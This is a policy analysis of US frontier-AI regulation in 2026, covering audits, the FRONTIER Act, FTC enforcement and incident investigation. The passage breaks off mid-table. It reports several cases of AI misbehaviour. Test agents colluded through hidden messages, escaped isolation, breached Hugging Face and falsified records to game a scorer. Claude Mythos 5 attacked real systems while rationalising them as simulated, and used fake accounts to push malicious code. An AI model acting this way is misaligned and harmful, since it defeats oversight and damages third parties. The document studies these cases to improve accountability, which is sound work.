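The lack of safety standards is a weak objection to this audit, because the auditor only has to compare a company's conduct with its own document. The shortage of auditors is more serious. The audit duty starts about 18 months after Illinois signed the law, and the NYU center expects the law to create demand for auditors. California may help meet that demand. In September 2026 it enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

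### Compliance and adequacy in the FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would require separate reviews of compliance and adequacy. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer, each of which also has the duties of the tiers below it.

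| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; get an annual compliance audit; register with the government |
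| Very large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether its safety measures are adequate |

The federal bill's spending test would cover companies that the state laws regulate more lightly. A start-up with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in training costs falls below Illinois's revenue threshold but would count as large under the bill.

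The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois. The auditor would get timely access to the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs, although the company could require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking. The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. These requirements could stop a company from complying with the law by following a framework that has no substance. A company that materially changed its framework would have 30 days to publish a justification, but would not need permission for the change.

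The adequacy review is more ambitious. It would require every very large developer to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary has licensed to assess developers' safety practices. The IVO would report at least every six months and cover models that the company uses only internally. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), it would send each report to the government and the company at the same time. This would improve on current practice, in which a developer usually sees a review first and can ask for changes.

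The standard the IVO must apply is much less satisfactory. The IVO must judge whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model could pass, although many people would refuse a 1% chance of a disaster on that scale. The people who benefit may also not be the ones who bear the risk, and two competent IVOs could disagree about the probability.

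Each IVO would propose its own tests and methods in its licence application, and the Under Secretary would have to judge them adequate before granting the licence. This is close to the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark proposed, and it would need the same expertise in government.

### Who would license and watch the IVOs

To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would disclose its funding and revenue and check its own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a change compromised the IVO's independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. In the last case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to carry it out.

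These rules are stronger than anything in the companies' voluntary programmes, but the developer would still choose its IVO, and the bill doesn't pay IVOs from a common fund. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. This could work like the back-checks in Gujarat if the government used the power often and had a different organisation do the assessment.

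IVOs would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, because a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations would agree to assess a technology that might cause billions of dollars in damage. But Hadfield and Clark listed protection from liability among the reasons that credit rating agencies failed before 2008. With little to fear from the courts, IVOs would have only the threat of losing their licence to keep them careful, and the government might hesitate to revoke a licence with few IVOs in the market.

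After a bad assessment, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do, and the IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion on whether that was enough. The findings and the opinion would reach the Under Secretary within 30 days of the original report. A company would face a fine of up to $1 million a day for failing to respond or for denying the IVO access. The bill sets no specific fine for a company that responds by saying it disagrees and will do nothing, although the Under Secretary's regulations could require some corrective action.

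### Emergency orders

If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. The company would normally get advance notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip these steps if the danger was too immediate to allow them. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

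The penalties here are much heavier. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, but the Secretary or an officer chosen by the Secretary would conduct the hearing. The company could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds.

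These powers would also replace some improvised ones. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the Trump administration used export controls that month to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then rescinded the controls by the end of the month. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's procedure, so developers would know in advance what the government had to show and how long an order could last.

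### Three other ways to stop a model

A bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would set enforceable technical standards and get access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release. On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and preferred a role for "independent judges".

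Warner's 45 days would allow serious testing, but all of it would depend on government staff. The FRONTIER Act relies on private reviewers who would already know the company when a new model arrived, but it does not require them to finish assessing a model before its release. Warner's approach suits dangers that begin at release better, such as a model that helps people make weapons. The private reviewers would be better placed to catch a model that escapes during testing, long before release. A law could combine the two approaches. The executive order that President Trump signed in June already asks developers to give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to trusted partners, but compliance is voluntary.

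On October 16, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence under the draft, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a clause on state laws that it called "not precise enough".

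The biggest difference between the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft is when the government must justify stopping a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the model first and defend the decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft could leave it in use until the government had persuaded a judge. A mistaken order under the FRONTIER Act might cost a company weeks of revenue, but delay under Anthropic's draft might let a catastrophe happen. If the danger is imminent, it seems better to risk the lost revenue, provided that a court can review the order soon afterwards. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review is rather long to meet that condition.

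Cruz was also negotiating a bill with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would give developers a legal duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block some unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

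None of these proposals is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By December 1, Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add audits and disclosure about AI systems that help build their successors.

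Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when the session ends in early January, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed federal standards and independent audits that developers would have to pass before releasing the most dangerous models (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Cruz has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk next year (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*), but AP notes that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry.

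### When a broken promise is deception

US consumer protection law already covers some safety promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

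The FTC would have a fairly strong case against a developer whose website says, "We test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons before we release it", if the company released a model without the test. The statement would be false, and a reasonable reader would take it literally. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, so the company would have to show that its customers did not care about the claim.

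A promise to pause development would be much harder to enforce in this way. Because it concerns the future, it is false when made only if the company doesn't intend to keep it. If the company publicly withdraws the promise before breaking it, new customers have no false statement to rely on. The company could also argue that people subscribe to a chatbot because it is useful, and that few have read the company's safety framework. Employees and supporters may have relied on the promise far more than customers did, but the deception test is about consumers.

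The FTC has dealt with similar problems in privacy. In 2004 it settled a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' personal information and later did. The company had also rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it had already collected, which the FTC called unfair. That reasoning protects people who gave something up because of the old promise. It would be harder to apply to a safety framework, because a customer who paid for a chatbot last year has usually already received the service.

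The FTC's usual remedy is an order, often lasting 20 years, that bars the company from misleading people again and may require regular outside assessments. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision took away its quickest way to recover money for consumers. The large penalties come when a company violates an order. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

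In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation began that summer and that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

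With a subpoena, the FTC can legally compel a company to hand over internal documents, which most of the reviewers discussed so far cannot do. A subpoena does not mean that either company deceived anyone. But if the agency finds that a developer described its safeguards inaccurately, the resulting order could make accurate description a legal duty for that company long before Congress acts.

### Why strict enforcement can produce weaker promises

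Under all of these systems, someone must show that the company broke a promise, which is hard when the promise is vague. The NYU center quotes one developer's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company satisfies whether or not it asks an expert. Under deception law, a company accused of breaking a promise to be "industry-leading" or "responsible" can reply that this was puffery, a boast that no reasonable person would treat as a statement of fact. Even a clause that seems definite can fail in court if it has two plausible readings, which OpenAI said was true of the clause on long-range autonomy.

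Because the law penalises companies for violating their own frameworks, it gives them a reason to write vaguely. If one developer promises to finish its biological tests at least 14 days before each release, a rival promises "appropriate testing", and both finish ten days before, only the first has violated its framework, and it may owe California $1 million. Its lawyers will probably suggest the rival's wording for next year. The thin compliance document that Gallagher criticised fits this pattern, although fear of penalties may not have been the cause.

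Weak enforcement would avoid this effect, but it would make detailed promises unreliable. It would be better to take some of the choice away from the company. If regulations required every framework to state how many days before release testing must end, neither developer could gain by leaving the number out. The FRONTIER Act would allow the Under Secretary to write such a rule, and the EU's Code already requires measurable tiers of risk. California and Illinois law also base the size of a fine on the severity of the violation, so a court could impose a very small fine for tests that finished a few days late. Companies would have less to fear from precise promises if regulators said early on that they would use this discretion.

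### What size of fine would deter a company

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught is greater than the gain from breaking the rule. With a 50% chance of being caught, a single fine of $1 million deters gains below $500,000. At the same chance, a fine of $1 million a day for a violation that lasts 90 days totals $90 million and deters gains below $45 million.

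The state fines are large enough to deter some violations. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. A developer that skipped the Illinois audit would save roughly that much, but it would almost certainly be caught because it has to publish the report, and the $1 million fine should be enough to outweigh the savings.

Fines may not deter a developer from releasing a model early, however. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 10%, or about $8 million a day. Releasing it a week before the promised safeguards are ready would bring in about $58 million extra. A single $1 million fine would be tiny by comparison. Under the FRONTIER Act, a week's violation would cost at most $7 million, or $3.5 million after allowing for a 50% chance of escaping the penalty. The revenue figures are invented and ignore the company's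 costs, but the gap is wide enough that more realistic figures might not close it.

Unlike a single fine, a daily fine grows with the length of the violation, but so does the company's gain. At a 50% chance of being caught, a fine of $1 million a day deters gains below $500,000 a day, whether the violation lasts a week or a year. The company in the example would gain $8 million a day, so this fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. The fine of $10 million a day for violating an emergency order would be enough if the chance of being caught were above about 82%.

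A fine that grows with the company avoids part of this problem. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is $900 million. At a 50% chance of being caught, that would deter violations that gain the company less than $450 million. It would be enough to deter the week-early release, but not a violation that brought in $8 million a day for three months. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real deterrent is weaker.

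Better detection can deter violations as much as a bigger fine. Raising the chance of being caught from 10% to 50% increases the expected fine as much as multiplying the fine by five. Better detection also finds unintended problems. An audit that samples real logs may therefore deter more than a law with a high maximum penalty and no one checking for violations.

A company whose violation is exposed can also lose customers, staff and government contracts. If a violation had a 50% chance of being detected, and detection would bring a $1 million fine and $200 million in lost business, the developer's expected loss would be about $100 million, nearly all of it from lost business. That would deter violations that gained the developer less than this amount, but only if customers would find out and care. Several companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul had still not published them two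 years later, so they evidently did not expect severe damage to their reputations. Published audit reports might make lost business more likely by giving customers a clear finding to react to.

Court orders work differently because they can take away the gain from breaking a promise. A judge who orders a company to keep a model off the market until its safeguards are ready prevents it from profiting from an early release, and a company that disobeys risks contempt of court. The FRONTIER Act would let the federal attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, seek such orders to enforce compliance. Lau and colleagues report that Florida is already asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. But an order has to come in time, because a court can stop a release that a regulator knows about in advance but can't undo the theft of a model's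 weights or an attack that an AI agent has already carried out.

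## How are AI safety failures investigated?

No US agency has the specific job of investigating AI failures. The company whose model caused the harm usually holds the evidence, runs the main investigation, decides how much to publish and chooses which outsiders may take part. The best-documented example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They left one another messages on a server that supplied software packages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026)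 gives most of the dates below.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the server during training | An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access at about this time |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the server during a hacking test | Responders followed up an alert and found the messages; on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
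| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover and took the server offline |
| July 7 | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again | |
| July 11–13 | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced a breach; OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected |
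| July 19 | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert went off, and responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | OpenAI told the public |

OpenAI recognised its own models' role nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face, and almost eight weeks after its staff first saw agents reach the internet this way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

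The staff who saw those signals had some excuse, because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, which makes an alert easy to explain away. But responders knew about the message board on June 27, and eight days later the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know it existed or understand why it mattered. They repaired the server and restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken it over.

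The alert on July 19 concerned OpenAI's own systems and had no apparent link to Hugging Face. Responders made the connection the next day, when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might have traced the attack to OpenAI even if its agents had stopped on July 13.

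Victims don't always notice an intrusion. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations, and the two that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not detected the intrusions. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have searched its test records for such incidents that summer.

### Who must be told, and how fast

California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The limit falls to 24 hours in California and Illinois if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice sets its deadlines by type of harm: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

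OpenAI went public one day after making the connection, and a report to the authorities that day would have met all these deadlines. Stricter deadlines would not have helped Hugging Face, because the delay came before OpenAI understood what had happened. Under the Illinois law, for example, the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). A company that monitors its agents badly may therefore discover an incident late and still meet the deadline.

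The state laws also might not cover an attack like this one. Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident includes unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. None of these happened at Hugging Face. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that increases catastrophic risk, and California's law has a similar clause. The agents falsified some of their records, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and that this made a catastrophe no more likely. The EU's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits better, although the model behind most of the attack was never on the market, which might complicate the case.

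The warnings in May and June were even further from meeting these definitions, yet they are the events a regulator would most have wanted to hear about. Airlines report near misses as well as crashes because the same faults often cause both. An AI law could similarly require a report whenever an agent gets out of its test environment or takes administrator control of a system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt.

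Companies do not disclose every failure. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

### Employees who speak up

When a company keeps an incident to itself, its employees may be the only people who can reveal it. Whistleblower laws protect them by forbidding the employer to punish them for doing so. At OpenAI, a team had seen agents reach the internet in May, and on-call staff had discussed stopping a test in June. An employee who disagreed with how the company handled either event could have told a regulator weeks before the attack, if they knew whom to tell and did not expect to lose their job.

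California's law protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done about their report. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

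Illinois protects contractors as well, Crowell & Moring note. This matters because outside firms do some of the riskiest work. An outside partner built all the tests in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems, and one of the partner's engineers could well have noticed the open internet connection before anyone at Anthropic did.

These protections mostly cover reports to governments and managers. An employee who takes the same concern to METR or a journalist has less protection in California, and OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October shows how quickly disputes over such contacts can arise. The EU's whistleblower directive goes further by protecting people who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. A US law could also protect staff who report concerns to accredited outside investigators.

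### Keeping the evidence

Investigators of an AI incident depend on records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI preserved the storage of the server it took offline on July 5, and on July 20 it copied the messages from the rebuilt server. By then, agents had held administrator access to the rebuilt server and could have changed or deleted messages. METR's researchers thought this unlikely but could not rule it out.

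Other records were incomplete for more ordinary reasons. A reset of an agent's computing environment wiped part of the transcript. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their actions.

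Stopping an incident can also hinder its investigation. By July 25 OpenAI had shut down the research model that drove most of the attack, and it moved the copies into restricted storage. This was a sensible precaution, but researchers could no longer question the model or rerun its decisions. The model still exists, so a later investigator could do both if OpenAI agreed or a law required it.

### Six days at OpenAI

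When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it was conducting a review with outside advisers, overseen by a board committee. Executives at other AI companies pressed for details. Fortune reported that OpenAI promised a technical report on July 24 but gave no date for it. Soon after, according to Fortune, Hugging Face published a 23-page account of the attack and OpenAI added a seven-point update. OpenAI published its full report on August 26.

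METR published its own findings the same day, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had agreed terms with OpenAI on July 29. They expected to spend two days on its premises but had six in all, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised problems with the data.

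The researchers could answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed. OpenAI had requested the last question. It also set the period covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The researchers were not to assess the safeguards, OpenAI's handling of the incident, or its planned fixes.

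The inquiry therefore covered the agents' conduct, not the company's. No outsider has examined why staff let the June test continue, or why the people in charge did not learn what staff knew. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set. To check coverage, METR drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript each one came from. It estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI staff but could not use the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to that model either.

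Three people could not read this much material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 working years to read at 250 words a minute. METR had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind the other 5% of the attackers, so the company's own model was in effect helping to investigate itself. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One analysis agent failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively, another missed a large amount of data, and a third invented differences between two datasets. The researchers could check only part of the model's work. METR saw no sign of deliberate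 lying but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

A model from another developer would have been less likely to favour the attackers, but using one could have exposed OpenAI's secrets to a competitor. If an open-weight model was good enough for the job, an investigator could avoid this risk by running it on a secure machine.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR still stood by its conclusions.

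Even so, the inquiry established that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. It also found that one agent had assigned work to hundreds of others, and that some had sacrificed their own chances of passing to gather information for the rest. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified, always on a small scale.

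OpenAI's report describes agents trying to steal solutions from Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because they could already produce the right answers but wrongly expected it to check their methods too. If METR is right, guarding the answers more closely would not have removed the reason for the attack.

### What METR had asked for

In July, before these terms were public, METR listed what a full inquiry into an agent's misbehaviour should cover. It wanted companies to log all such incidents (it had already counted 44) and outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the list.

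| A full inquiry | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and in what conditions? | Answered |
| How did the agents reason, and did they deceive people or collude? | Answered, with some gaps in the data |
| Would they have done something worse in other circumstances? | Out of scope |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | Out of scope |
| Would the planned fixes work? | Out of scope |
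| Access to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts | Most of the relevant ones |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data, and experiments that remove parts of it | None |

METR had said that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was a reasonable example of the narrower kind. But it left out the questions that would help predict the next incident, and nobody has published independent answers to them.

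### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's experience shows why an investigator needs to run the model. In its first account, on July 30, the company described its three incidents as closer to operational failures. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models kept writing that everything they saw was simulated, and Anthropic took this to mean they believed it.

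In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation after its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. The model kept attacking even when they gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable. They concluded that it had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. An investigator with only the transcripts might have kept the first explanation, as Anthropic did for several weeks. METR could not run this experiment on OpenAI's research model.

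Anthropic announced on September 9 that METR would independently investigate these three incidents and the fourth, which the company had found in August. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. These terms address two of the OpenAI inquiry's main weaknesses, its fixed dates and shortage of time.

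Eight weeks after the announcement would have been early November, but METR's updates up to late November listed no report on the incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's November 5 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was a separate project.

### Who checks the fix

OpenAI plans to isolate its research systems better, monitor agents' reasoning more widely and set fixed triggers for escalating misbehaviour. The new protocol will also specify who may stop a test, the decision that went wrong in June. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee have reviewed these plans. METR published an outside test of OpenAI's monitoring in October, but it examined the system as it stood on July 21, so its results reflect the earlier monitoring more than the repairs.

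OpenAI also reports that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This benefits customers but is less relevant to internal tests, where OpenAI deliberately removes such protections.

A developer can also fix the wrong problem. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the improvement meant.

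The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had an incident in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they recognise the test. If they recognise the test, the improvement may disappear as soon as a model faces a situation that looks real.

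Congress has asked questions too. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI 16 questions to answer by October 1. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote separately with a deadline of September 24, midian182 reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Senators can draw attention to a company's failures and, through their committees, demand documents, but they are not equipped to analyse a thousand transcripts or test a repair.

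### How the United States investigates plane crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with major accidents in other kinds of transport. Its investigators can enter the site, examine wreckage, copy records and compel testimony without an invitation from the airline, which cannot limit the questions they investigate.

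The National Transportation Safety Board lets manufacturers, airlines and unions help gather facts, but it keeps their lawyers out and writes the analysis itself. In June 2024, after Boeing gave reporters non-public details of an investigation, the board cut off the company's access to the information investigators were collecting. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company under investigation controlled the investigators' access to information.

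The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign blame. Litigants cannot use its conclusions about probable cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use its investigators' factual reports. Pilots and engineers therefore have somewhat less to fear from admitting a mistake, but prosecutors and the FAA, the aviation regulator, can still pursue their own cases.

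It publishes its reports and most of the supporting evidence, with exceptions set by law. For example, it cannot release cockpit voice recordings, but it can publish a transcript of the relevant parts. This would be a useful model for AI, where a company may have good reason to keep raw reasoning or training details secret. The law would define the exceptions, and the investigator would apply them.

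The board cannot enforce its recommendations. In 2018 it asked the FAA to require cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound instead of two. The FAA had still not done so in January 2024, when a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The crew landed safely, but nobody stopped the recorder in time, and it recorded over the sound from the emergency. Congress ordered the longer recorders that May. Regulators and companies still adopt most of the board's recommendations, partly because ignoring one looks bad if another accident follows. The Department of Transportation must also reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation it receives.

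### What an AI investigation board would need

An AI board would need more legal power over companies than the NTSB does, because nearly all the evidence is on the developer's computers rather than in wreckage at a crash site. The law would have to let investigators copy transcripts, question staff in private, search training data and run the models involved, including any the company had withdrawn. Developers would also have to keep complete logs, the equivalent of flight recorders, for a fixed period and store them where the agents being logged can't access them.

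The board would need to choose which incidents to investigate fully, because it could not plausibly hire enough staff to investigate them all. METR's 44 incidents came from just a handful of companies. The board could collect short reports on every incident and fully investigate those in which agents reached outside systems, worked together or hid what they had done. Serious near misses should qualify, since requiring deaths would have excluded the attack on Hugging Face.

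The board would also need its own computing power, secure premises, and staff who could earn far more at a developer. METR's bill of about $400,000 for six days of AI analysis is small for a government, but recruiting qualified people would be harder. The board might have to borrow specialists from groups like METR, which would then work under the board's legal powers instead of a contract with the company.

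Investigators should be independent of the regulator as well as the companies. The NTSB can criticise the FAA because the two are separate agencies. A government office that licensed a developer's reviewers or approved its safety plan should not lead the inquiry when the plan fails.

The NTSB usually takes a year or more to finish a major investigation, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. But the NTSB publishes preliminary facts within about a month. An AI board could do the same, then issue urgent recommendations while the model or closely related ones were still in use. A regulator would then have to adopt each recommendation or explain its refusal within weeks, because a delay like the one over cockpit recorders would outlast many generations of models.

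## When can one developer rely on a rival's safety commitments?

OpenAI paused some of its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. A company that pauses training gives its rivals time to catch up or pull ahead, so its willingness to pause depends partly on whether it expects them to be cautious too. Altman said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

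In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies described the same problem in an open letter, reproduced in full in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing it, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

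### What the frameworks say about competitors

OpenAI may weaken its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI introduced this clause in April 2025 with four conditions. It must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework that contains it (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)). In September, OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version to Astra.

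Anthropic's clauses mostly work in the opposite direction. The current version of its policy lists three situations in which competitors' progress or safeguards would oblige Anthropic to do more:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
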